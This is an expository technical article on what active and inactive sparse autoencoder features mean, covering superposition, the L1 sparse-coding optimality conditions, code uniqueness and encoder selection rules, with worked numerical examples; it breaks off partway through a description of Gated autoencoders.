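# What Active and Inactive Sparse Autoencoder Features Represent

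## Activations, dictionaries and sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger neural network as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Researchers train sparse autoencoders mostly on language models, hoping that each vector will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a security hole in a piece of code. For any one word, nearly all the vectors get a coefficient of zero and the rest get a positive one. Whether a positive coefficient means that something is present, and a zero means that it is absent, depends on how the autoencoder computes them.

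### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one list per token at every layer. An image model does the same for small patches of the image. Each list is called an activation vector, and the network's design fixes its length. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer with 512 numbers per token, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses vectors with 768 numbers per image patch.

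Interpreting an activation vector one number at a time, by asking what makes each number large, works badly because a single position in the list (a "neuron") can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

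The alternative is to look for directions. A direction in the space of activation vectors is a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts this way. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it, the activation vector h for an input x is approximately

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

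where ρⱼ(x) measures how far property j ("is written in French", say) holds of the input, and wⱼ is the direction for that property. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that only the step from properties to vectors has to be linear. Working out from raw text whether a property holds can be as complicated as you like. They also give a reason to expect directions, which is that the next layer can pick out a direction with one weighted sum.

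It is still a hypothesis, and probably incomplete. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent work in which some meaningful properties have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

### More concepts than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model would presumably benefit from representing far more than 512 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions overlap slightly, a concept that is present also affects measurements along neighbouring directions. This interference is rare if most concepts are absent most of the time, so the benefit of representing more concepts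 may outweigh it.

Elhage and colleagues showed the tradeoff in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial quantities, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all five were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each quantity was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

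Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a concept can be present even though its reading is zero. Two concepts, A and B, are each present independently with probability p, and a single number h stores both by adding 1 if A is present and subtracting 1 if B is. The reading for A is h if h is positive and 0 otherwise, and the reading for B applies the same rule to −h. Both readings are correct whenever at most one concept is present, but when both are present, h is 0 and both concepts are read as absent. For p = 0.01, the scheme still accounts for about 99% of the variance in each concept, whereas no purely linear reading accounts for more than half. But the reading for A is zero in 1% of the cases where A is present. The same problem arises when three concepts are stored as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Any one concept alone can be read exactly, but all three at equal strength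 sum to the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish that case from one where all three are absent.

Following earlier work, Shi and colleagues say that concepts are in superposition when their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover every concept's value to a stated accuracy. Requiring overlap excludes some polysemantic neurons. For example, rotating a set of perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to two concepts, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost.

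### The standard sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors really are sums of a few directions out of many, one might hope to find the directions by training a second network to write activation vectors in that form. Call the activation vector x. The autoencoder has m features, usually many more than x has numbers. Each feature i owns two vectors and a number: an encoder row wᵢ, an encoder bias cᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The encoder computes a score for each feature, the pre-activation, and a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps a positive score as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

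fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The decoder then builds the reconstruction x̂, which should resemble x:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_m(x)·d_m

Here b is the decoder bias, one fixed vector that is the same for every input. The decoder directions together make up the dictionary (each one is an atom, in the older vocabulary), and the list of all the coefficients fᵢ(x) is the code for x. Training adjusts all of these parameters to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activation vectors:

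‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is proportional to the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. This penalty assumes that every decoder direction has length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that without some such condition, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. They avoid this by multiplying each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction.

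Details differ between groups. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different cᵢ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use one vector per feature as both encoder row and decoder direction, and have no decoder bias. Other designs replace ReLU with a different rule for which scores to keep.

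A feature is active at an activation vector if its coefficient there is positive, and inactive if the coefficient is zero. The coefficient is never negative, because ReLU never returns a negative number. The features active at one activation vector form its active set, and L0 is the size of that set, usually averaged over many tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, as about 2% of features did in the smallest autoencoder and 65% in the largest. A zero from a dead feature gives no information about a particular token, because the feature is zero on every token.

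The method comes from vision research. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) described a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions. Olshausen and Field searched for functions that would give a small squared error with most weights near zero. One of the three penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values, which is the same as the penalty above when the coefficients are non-negative. On 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten nature photographs, their 192 functions became small, oriented, edge-like patterns much like those that drive simple cells in the visual cortex. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) used more functions than the input has dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. They found the weights by solving a new optimisation problem for each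 image, whereas an autoencoder computes its code in a single pass through the encoder. According to Bricken and colleagues, other researchers then applied sparse coding to word vectors and later to the internal layers of language models. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on two small open models. A month later, Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model to learn dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They had first tried several classic sparse coding algorithms, but chose the autoencoder because it copes with very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

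### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose activation vectors have two numbers, the autoencoder has three features, and the decoder bias is b = (0.5, 1). The vector to encode is x = (3, 2). The encoder rows are (1, −0.5), (−1, 1) and (0.2, 0.8), with encoder biases 0, −0.5 and −1.2. The scores are then 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 for feature 1, −3 + 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 for feature 2, and 0.6 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 1 for feature 3.

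| | Score | Coefficient | Decoder direction | Added to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | none | none | none | (0.5, 1) |
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Feature 2 | −1.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Total | | | | (3.1, 1.8) |

The active set is features 1 and 3, so L0 is 2. The reconstruction differs from x by (−0.1, 0.2), a squared error of 0.05. Feature 2 contributes nothing, so replacing its decoder direction with any other vector would not change the reconstruction of this x. The bias is added whatever the code is, so if all three features were inactive, the reconstruction would be (0.5, 1). The bias can therefore represent a property that every activation vector shares, without any feature being active for it.

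The score of −1.5 also cannot be recovered from the code, because a score of −0.001 would have given the same zero. A zero therefore does not show how close the feature came to being active.

The reconstruction can have a component along feature 2's direction, (0, 1), even when feature 2 adds nothing. Here, feature 3 contributes 0.8 in that direction. The code (2.6, 0.8, 0), with feature 2 active and feature 3 inactive, gives the same reconstruction, (3.1, 1.8). The sparsity penalty is lower for the first code because its coefficients sum to 3 rather than 3.4, but the reconstructed vector itself gives no reason to choose one code over the other.

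Coefficients can't be negative, so a feature can only add its direction to the reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes each reconstruction, apart from the bias, as lying in a cone spanned by a few dictionary directions. If a network represented two opposite properties as opposite directions along one line, the autoencoder would need a separate feature for each.

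### Features, concepts and the two inferences

From here on, a feature is a unit of the autoencoder, and a concept is a property of the input, or of the network's state, that a person can name. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Elhage and colleagues used it for something close to a concept. They considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as a property that humans understand, or as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they tentatively favoured the third definition. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the two. They assume that unknown "network features" generate the activation vectors, and they train "dictionary features" in the hope that each network feature will have a close match among them.

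The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and small coefficients, which does not guarantee that match. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate matter that needs its own test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the decoder directions "candidate" feature directions and warns against treating them as the one true set. The match also need not be one to one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats it as a relation in which one unit may correspond to several unrelated concepts and several units may correspond to the same concept.

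Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition implies both that the concept is present when the feature is active and that it is absent when the feature is inactive. Bricken and colleagues tested these inferences separately, as specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is usually present) and sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is usually active). A feature can have high specificity but low sensitivity. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds almost only to apostrophes but is inactive on many of them, to which other features respond instead.

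When a concept is rare, the second inference, from "inactive" to "absent", looks more reliable than it is. If ten of 1,000 tokens carry the concept, and a feature is active on two of those ten and nowhere else, its specificity is perfect but its sensitivity is only 20%. The concept is absent from 990 of the 998 tokens where the feature is inactive, so the inference is right more than 99% of the time but still misses eight of the ten cases. Sensitivity is therefore the figure to check, but papers often don't report it. For their showcase features, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish specificity and influence on the model's behaviour, but not sensitivity.

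An active feature may not mean that a concept is present. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes ordinary neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. A steady input, such as a bias, keeps the neuron active, and the concept's arrival lowers its activation. In principle, an encoder row with a negative weight and a positive encoder bias could do the same in a sparse autoencoder. An active feature would then be good evidence that the concept is missing.

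A sentence can be sarcastic even if the activation vector at the layer under study does not encode the sarcasm. A zero on a sarcasm feature would then describe the vector correctly, even though it would be wrong about the sentence. The vector can also encode sarcasm when no autoencoder feature labelled for it is active. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against equating an inactive feature with absent information.

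## What sparse coding theory says about positive and zero coefficients

Suppose the dictionary is correct and the encoder's single pass is replaced by an exact search for the best code, as in sparse coding. If a zero is hard to interpret even then, a better encoder won't remove the difficulty.

### The optimality conditions

Let x be an activation vector with the decoder bias already subtracted, and let d₁, …, d_m be atoms of length one. The problem is to choose coefficients zᵢ ≥ 0 that minimise

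½‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m)‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

This is the autoencoder's training loss for a single vector, except that the dictionary no longer changes and the coefficients can take any non-negative values. The ½ simplifies the algebra and makes λ here half as large as in the training loss. The second term is an L1 penalty, since the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values. Statisticians call the version that also allows negative coefficients the lasso.

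Write r for the residual, meaning x minus its reconstruction, and call the dot product dᵢ · r the atom's correlation with the residual. Raising zᵢ by a tiny amount t lowers the error term by about t(dᵢ · r) and raises the penalty by tλ. If zᵢ is positive at the optimum, neither raising nor lowering it can help, so the two effects must balance exactly. If zᵢ is zero, it can only go up, so the gain must not exceed the cost:

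dᵢ · r = λ if zᵢ > 0

dᵢ · r ≤ λ if zᵢ = 0

The objective is convex, so every local minimum is global and the optimality conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) reviews this standard result. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Tibshirani (2012) gives the conditions for the lasso, where an inactive atom's correlation with the residual must lie between −λ and λ. With non-negative coefficients there is no lower limit, so an atom that points directly away from the residual also gets a coefficient of zero.

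Both conditions refer to the residual r, not x. A zero coefficient means that adding the atom to those already active would reduce the error by too little to offset the penalty, though the atom may still closely resemble x. The optimum never reconstructs x perfectly while any atom is active, even if x is an exact sum of atoms, because an active atom must have correlation λ with r.

*Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) derives the lasso reconstruction geometrically, by projecting the data x onto a polyhedron, a region with flat walls. In the non-negative problem, the region consists of all vectors whose correlation with every atom is at most λ, and each atom contributes one wall. The residual is the point in this region nearest to x. An atom can be active only if the residual lies on its wall, and if x is inside the region, every coefficient is zero.

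### Two overlapping atoms

Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) be two atoms, with a dot product of 0.8. Let x = d₁ and λ = 0.1. The solution is z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0, which leaves a residual of (0.1, 0). This is optimal because the residual's correlation with d₁ is 0.1, which equals λ as it must for an active atom, and its correlation with d₂ is 0.08, which is below λ. The coefficient of d₂ is zero even though its correlation with x is 0.8. If d₂ were the only atom in the dictionary, its coefficient would be 0.7.

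Here the zero is correct because x contains no d₂. If x also contains a little d₂, so that x = d₁ + εd₂, then the best z₁ with z₂ held at zero is 0.9 + 0.8ε, which leaves the residual (0.1, 0.6ε). The correlation of d₂ with that residual is 0.08 + 0.36ε, which stays at or below 0.1 until ε exceeds 0.02/0.36, or about 0.056.

| True amount of d₂ (ε) | Correlation of d₂ with x | Correlation of d₂ with the residual | z₁ | z₂ |
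|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.944 | 0.044 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.944 | 0.144 |

At ε = 0.05, the vector contains d₂, but the code represents most of that addition with d₁, whose coefficient rises from 0.90 to 0.94.

For any two atoms with dot product c, the same calculation gives a threshold of λ/(1 + c). The threshold is λ for perpendicular atoms and can be far higher for atoms that point in roughly opposite directions. With d₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and c = −0.8, the threshold is 0.5. The vector x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ contains the second atom at half the strength of the first, but the optimal code gives the second atom a coefficient of zero. The dot product of x and d₂ is −0.3, because d₁ contributes −0.8 and the second atom contributes only 0.5.

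The example also shows shrinkage, the tendency of the penalty to make positive coefficients too small. The true amount of d₁ in the first row is 1, but the code has z₁ = 0.9 because that gives a lower total of error and penalty. At z₁ = 1, the error term would be 0 and the penalty 0.1, for a total of 0.1. At z₁ = 0.9, the error term is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.09, for a total of 0.095.

How much a coefficient shrinks depends on which other atoms are active. Tibshirani gives a formula for the active coefficients which, when all of them are positive, reads

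z_A = (D_Aᵀ D_A)⁻¹ (D_Aᵀ x − λ1)

where the columns of D_A are the active atoms and 1 is a vector of ones. Without the λ term, this would be ordinary least squares, which recovers the true amounts whenever x is an exact sum of the active atoms. The λ term subtracts a correction that depends on how the atoms overlap. In the table, d₁ loses 0.1 when it is active alone, but each atom loses 0.056 when both are active. With c = −0.8, each would lose 0.5. The same coefficient can therefore stand for different true amounts in two vectors with different active sets.

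### How atoms compete

When one atom accounts for a part of x that a second atom could also fit, the second atom's coefficient falls, possibly to zero. This is called explaining away, and it is easiest to see in algorithms that build the code step by step.

*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) describes matching pursuit, which builds a reconstruction of x one atom at a time. The residual starts as x. At each step, the algorithm picks the atom with the largest absolute correlation with the residual, adds that atom to the reconstruction with the correlation as its coefficient, and subtracts the same scaled atom from the residual.

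With the original two atoms and x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (1.4, 0.3), the correlations with x are 1.4 for d₁ and 1.3 for d₂. The algorithm picks d₁ with coefficient 1.4, leaving a residual of (0, 0.3), and the correlation of d₂ drops from 1.3 to 0.18. If the algorithm stops here, d₂ gets a zero, even though x contains it at half the strength of d₁. If it continues, it gives d₂ a coefficient of 0.18, lowers the coefficient of d₁ by 0.144, and then makes smaller corrections, so that the coefficients converge to the true amounts, 1 and 0.5. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all the chosen coefficients by least squares after each step, so it reaches 1 and 0.5 as soon as it has picked both atoms. It doesn't shrink the coefficients because it has no penalty. A zero from either algorithm means that it didn't pick the atom before it stopped, which depends on the stopping rule as well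 as on x.

Christopher Rozell and colleagues made the competition simultaneous in 2008 with their locally competitive algorithm, which *Sparse Coding by Spiking Neural Networks* (2017) describes as the first neural network model that aimed to solve the lasso. Each atom has a unit with an internal state uᵢ, which changes over time, and an output zᵢ. *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) writes out the dynamics, which for non-negative coefficients become

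τ · duᵢ/dt = dᵢ · x − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) zⱼ

zᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − λ)

where τ sets the speed. The first term drives the unit according to how well its atom matches x. The last term inhibits it in proportion to the output of every other unit and the overlap between their atoms. (If two atoms have a negative dot product, this term is an excitation instead.) An inactive unit has no output and so inhibits nothing, and Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, accordingly describes the competition as usually one-way.

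Once the states stop changing, uᵢ equals dᵢ · r + zᵢ. An active unit has zᵢ = uᵢ − λ, so dᵢ · r = λ. An inactive unit has uᵢ ≤ λ, so dᵢ · r ≤ λ. These are the optimality conditions again, so the resting state is the solution of the L1 problem.

For x = d₁, both units start at zero and rise, because d₂ also matches x well. The second unit's state passes the threshold of 0.1 and climbs to almost 0.4. As the first unit's output keeps growing, it inhibits the second unit more strongly and pushes its state back down. At rest the second unit's state is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, just under the threshold, so its final output is zero even though it was active earlier in the computation.

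*WARP-LCA* (2024) explains that the algorithm can replace the soft threshold above, which subtracts λ, with a hard threshold, which leaves a state above λ unchanged. This amounts to penalising the number of active atoms instead of the total size of their coefficients. It removes the shrinkage, but the problem is no longer convex, and *WARP-LCA* reports substantial trouble with local optima. These occur even with the two-atom dictionary. With a hard threshold of 0.1 and x = d₁ + 0.2d₂, the network can settle at z = (1, 0.2), which is correct, or at z = (1.16, 0), where inhibition from the first unit holds the second at 0.072, below the threshold. The result depends on the starting values, so the second atom can be active or inactive for the same x, dictionary and threshold.

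### When the sparsest code is unique

With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes reconstruct the same vector if negative coefficients are allowed. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, draw the consequence for sparse autoencoders: the code is meaningful only if the method makes a consistent sparse choice among the many codes that fit. Sparsity does not always settle the choice, however. Consider four atoms of length one in three dimensions:

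p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), q = (0.6, −0.8, 0), s = (0.6, 0, 0.8), t = (0.6, 0, −0.8)

The vector (1.2, 0, 0) equals both p + q and s + t. Both codes are exact, with two active atoms and coefficients that sum to 2. If the four atoms stood for four concepts, we could not tell from the vector whether p and q were present or s and t were.

Adding an L1 penalty still leaves more than one best code. With λ = 0.1, the best code on p and q gives each a coefficient of 0.861, and so does the best code on s and t. Giving all four atoms a coefficient of 0.431 is just as good. Tibshirani proves that the lasso always has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all solutions have the same reconstruction and the same sum of absolute coefficients, though their active sets can differ. In one of his numerical examples, with ten variables and five observations, two algorithms solved the same problem, one with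 four active variables and the other with three.

Exact ties like these are rare. Tibshirani shows that the solution is unique for every x if the atoms are in general position, which happens with probability one when they are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But a unique solution can be only slightly better than the alternatives. If p and q tilt slightly toward the vector, so that their first number is 0.61 instead of 0.60, the solution uses only p and q. The correlation of s and t with the residual is then 0.0984, just below the 0.1 they need to become active.

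Whether a vector has a unique code with the fewest atoms, regardless of the penalty, depends on the spark of the dictionary. Donoho and Elad coined this term for the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. A code that uses fewer than half that many atoms is the unique sparsest code for its vector. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) prove this in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Subtracting two different codes for the same vector gives a combination of atoms that sums to zero. Such a combination needs at least as many atoms as the spark, so the two codes together must use at least that many. If one uses fewer than half, the other must therefore use more than half.

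The four atoms above have a spark of 4, because p + q − s − t = 0 and any three of them are independent. Only codes with a single atom are therefore guaranteed to be unique, and the ambiguous vector needed two. Random atoms in an n-dimensional space have the largest possible spark, n + 1, which makes every code with up to n/2 atoms unique, or up to 256 atoms for a 512-dimensional activation vector. However, finding the spark of a given dictionary requires searching through combinations of atoms, which is infeasible for a large dictionary.

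Coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, used such measures to extend earlier results about dictionaries made of two perpendicular bases. Their bound says that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a code with m atoms is the unique sparsest one if

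m < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Tropp shows that orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both find this code under the same condition. Basis pursuit minimises the L1 norm among codes that reconstruct the vector exactly.

This guarantee covers few active atoms at the sizes used for language models. According to Tropp, any dictionary of N atoms in d dimensions has a coherence of at least √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))). For Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary, with 131,072 atoms in 512 dimensions, that minimum is 0.044, so the guarantee covers at most 11 active atoms. Templeton and colleagues reported that at most about 300 were active on the average token. Covering 300 would require a coherence below 1/599, which a dictionary of a million or more atoms could reach only if the activation vectors had over 250,000 dimensions.

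Recovery can still succeed when the coherence condition fails, because coherence measures only the pair of atoms that overlap most. Tropp gives the example of a family of decaying pulses, each starting one step after the last. Neighbouring pulses have a dot product of 0.2, and the overlap shrinks as pulses get further apart. For these pulses, the coherence condition guarantees recovery for at most two active atoms, but a condition based on the sum of one atom's overlaps with many others guarantees it for any finite number.

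The restricted isometry property gives a more generous guarantee. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state it for a dictionary matrix D, whose columns are the atoms, as

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every code h with at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ is below 1, the dictionary cannot turn such a code into the zero vector. The limit is 2k because the difference between two codes with k active atoms each can have up to 2k nonzero entries. Two different codes of that size must then produce different vectors. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k·ln(N/k). For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the requirement at about 920 dimensions, far below the 4,096 of a typical language model. That estimate takes the constant to be one, and it applies to random directions. Directions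 for related concepts, such as two Slavic languages, may well overlap more than random ones do.

All of these theorems assume that x is exactly a sum of a few atoms, but Tropp notes that such vectors make up a vanishingly small part of the space. For a general vector, the best approximation with a fixed number of atoms can jump when the vector changes slightly, so two nearly identical activation vectors could have different active sets. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) shows that the code can still be recovered stably from noisy data if it is sparse enough and the atoms overlap little enough.

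### A positive coefficient for an absent atom

Even when only one code reconstructs x exactly, the L1 solution can activate an atom that x does not contain. Let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and let x = a + b. The three atoms are linearly independent, so the only exact code is 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. With λ = 0.1, the L1 solution is 0.7 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.3 for c. The residual is (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), whose correlation with each atom is 0.1, as the optimality conditions require.

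Shrinkage causes the error. If only a and b were active, each would have a coefficient of 0.9 and the residual would be (0.1, 0.1, 0). Since c overlaps with both, its correlation with that residual is 0.133, which is more than λ. The false coefficient is 3λ here, so a smaller penalty reduces it but never removes it. Basis pursuit avoids this error on this vector because it requires an exact reconstruction.

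Matching pursuit also goes wrong on this vector. The correlation with x is 1.33 for c and 1 for both a and b, so both versions of the algorithm pick c first. If limited to two atoms, orthogonal matching pursuit would select c and one of the true atoms. With a third step, it would have all three, and least squares would then set the coefficient of c to zero.

Tropp's Exact Recovery Condition identifies the dictionaries and active sets for which this can happen. Each atom outside the true active set has a best approximation as a combination of the atoms in the set. If the absolute values of the coefficients in that combination add up to less than 1 for every outside atom, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both recover the true code. For c, the best approximation is ⅔a + ⅔b, so the total is 4/3. An atom that overlaps moderately with several active atoms can therefore interfere with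 recovery more than one that overlaps strongly with a single active atom. In the two-atom example, the total for d₂ was 0.8, and its coefficient was correctly zero when x contained only d₁.

### The penalty as a prior

The L1 problem also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose that x arises as a sum of atoms plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each number, and that the coefficients are independent draws from an exponential distribution with density ν·exp(−νz). By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the probability density of a code given x is, up to a constant,

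‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m)‖²/(2σ²) + ν(z₁ + … + z_m)

Multiplying by σ² gives the original objective with λ = νσ², so the L1 solution is the most probable code under this model. If coefficients can also be negative, the matching prior is the Laplace distribution, which is exponential in both directions. The penalty is larger when the data are noisier or when coefficients are typically smaller. Shrinkage reflects the prior assumption that large coefficients are unlikely.

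Under an exponential prior, a coefficient has zero probability of being exactly zero. Every coefficient in the model is therefore positive, though perhaps tiny, and exact zeros appear only because the method outputs the single most probable code. For example, if there is one atom with σ = 0.1 and ν = 10, so that λ is again 0.1, and the atom's correlation with x is also 0.1, the optimal coefficient is zero. But the coefficient's distribution given x is the right half of a bell curve centered at zero. Its mean is 0.08, and the coefficient has about a one in three chance of being above 0.1. A prior closer to the idea that a concept is either present or absent would put some probability on exactly zero.

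The independence assumption is also doubtful for language, where the presence of one concept can change the probability of another. For example, a passage in French is much more likely than average to mention Paris. Suppose that d₂ accompanies d₁ in every vector, always at 5% of its strength. A prior that included this fact would give d₂ a coefficient of about 0.05 whenever d₁ was active. The independent prior applies the full penalty to d₂ each time, and as the table shows, the coefficient of d₂ is always zero. The independent prior also does not account for concepts that exclude each other, so it does not rule out a code that uses both.

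If two concepts often occur together, a dictionary may also contain an atom for the combination. Suppose the atoms for two concepts are e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and a third atom lies halfway between them at (0.707, 0.707). The vector e₁ + e₂ contains both concepts. Coding it with e₁ and e₂ takes coefficients that sum to 2, while coding it with the combined atom takes a single coefficient of 1.414. With λ = 0.1, the L1 solution has a coefficient of 1.314 on the combined atom and zero on the other two. Someone who had labelled only e₁ and e₂ would therefore find both inactive, even though the vector contains both concepts.

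## How the encoder decides which features are active

The trained encoder computes one score per feature, wᵢ · x + cᵢ, and a selection rule sets most of the scores to zero. The encoder does not search for the best code. A feature's score does not depend on which other features are active, so any explaining away has to come from the encoder rows or the selection rule.

### An encoder that copies the decoder

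The simplest encoder uses each atom as its own encoder row, so the score measures how closely x matches the atom. Suppose the atoms are again d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), with x = d₁ and an encoder bias of −0.1 for both features. The scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and both remain after ReLU because they are positive. The reconstruction is (1.46, 0.42), with a squared error of 0.39. The optimal code for λ = 0.1 is (0.9, 0), which has a squared error of 0.01. Feature 2 is active even though x contains no d₂, because the two atoms overlap.

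This encoder performs the first step of the proximal gradient method, a standard algorithm for the L1 problem, as Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK*. Each step adjusts the coefficients to reduce the squared error, subtracts λ from each and sets negative results to zero. Starting from an all-zero code with a step size of 1, the method reaches 0.9 and 0.7 after one step. Later steps use the residual, which reveals the overlap. The second step gives 0.34 and 0, and after some oscillation the thirteenth gives the optimal 0.9 and 0. An autoencoder takes only one step, but training can adjust its rows and biases to make that step more accurate.

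For these two atoms, the rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) with no biases are ideal. They give scores of 1 and 0 for x = d₁, and 1 and 0.5 for x = d₁ + 0.5d₂. The first row is perpendicular to d₂, so adding any amount of d₂ leaves feature 1's score unchanged, and the second row is perpendicular to d₁. Encoder and decoder directions differ because the decoder direction is what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder row has to respond to that direction but not to others that overlap with it. The drawback is that both rows have length 5/3, so random noise in x disturbs the scores 5/3 times as much as it would with copied rows.

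A linear encoder can recover the code here only because there are no more atoms than dimensions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) gives the general formula for linearly independent atoms. The code is (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀx, where the columns of D are the atoms. If we add a third atom in the same plane, its encoder row would have to be perpendicular to both d₁ and d₂. The only such vector in the plane is the zero vector, whose dot product with the third atom is also zero. Whenever atoms outnumber dimensions, at least one atom is a combination of the others, so no linear map can recover every code.

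A selection rule can still recover some sparse codes. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, an encoder whose rows copy those directions, with ReLU and no biases, returns the exact code for any single atom. For the sum of two atoms, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct two features are active, but their coefficients are half what they should be.

Some autoencoders reuse the decoder's weights in the encoder. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does so to halve the number of trained parameters, and cites Cunningham and colleagues' finding that this barely reduces performance. Such an encoder relies entirely on its biases and selection rule to deal with overlap between feature directions.

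### Thresholds: ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU

Under ReLU, the encoder bias acts as a learned threshold. A feature is active if wᵢ · x exceeds −cᵢ and zero otherwise, regardless of which other features are active. But ReLU also subtracts the threshold from every positive coefficient. With copied rows, a bias of −0.8 on feature 2 would set its coefficient to zero for x = d₁, but would also reduce it from 1 to 0.2 for x = d₂. The L1 penalty also pushes coefficients down during training, so it causes shrinkage even without this subtraction.

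Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2024. Their Gated autoencoder separates the decision to activate a feature from the size of its coefficient:

gate open if wᵢ · x + gᵢ > 0

coefficient = ReLU(sᵢ(wᵢ · x) + aᵢ) if the gate is open, and 0 otherwise

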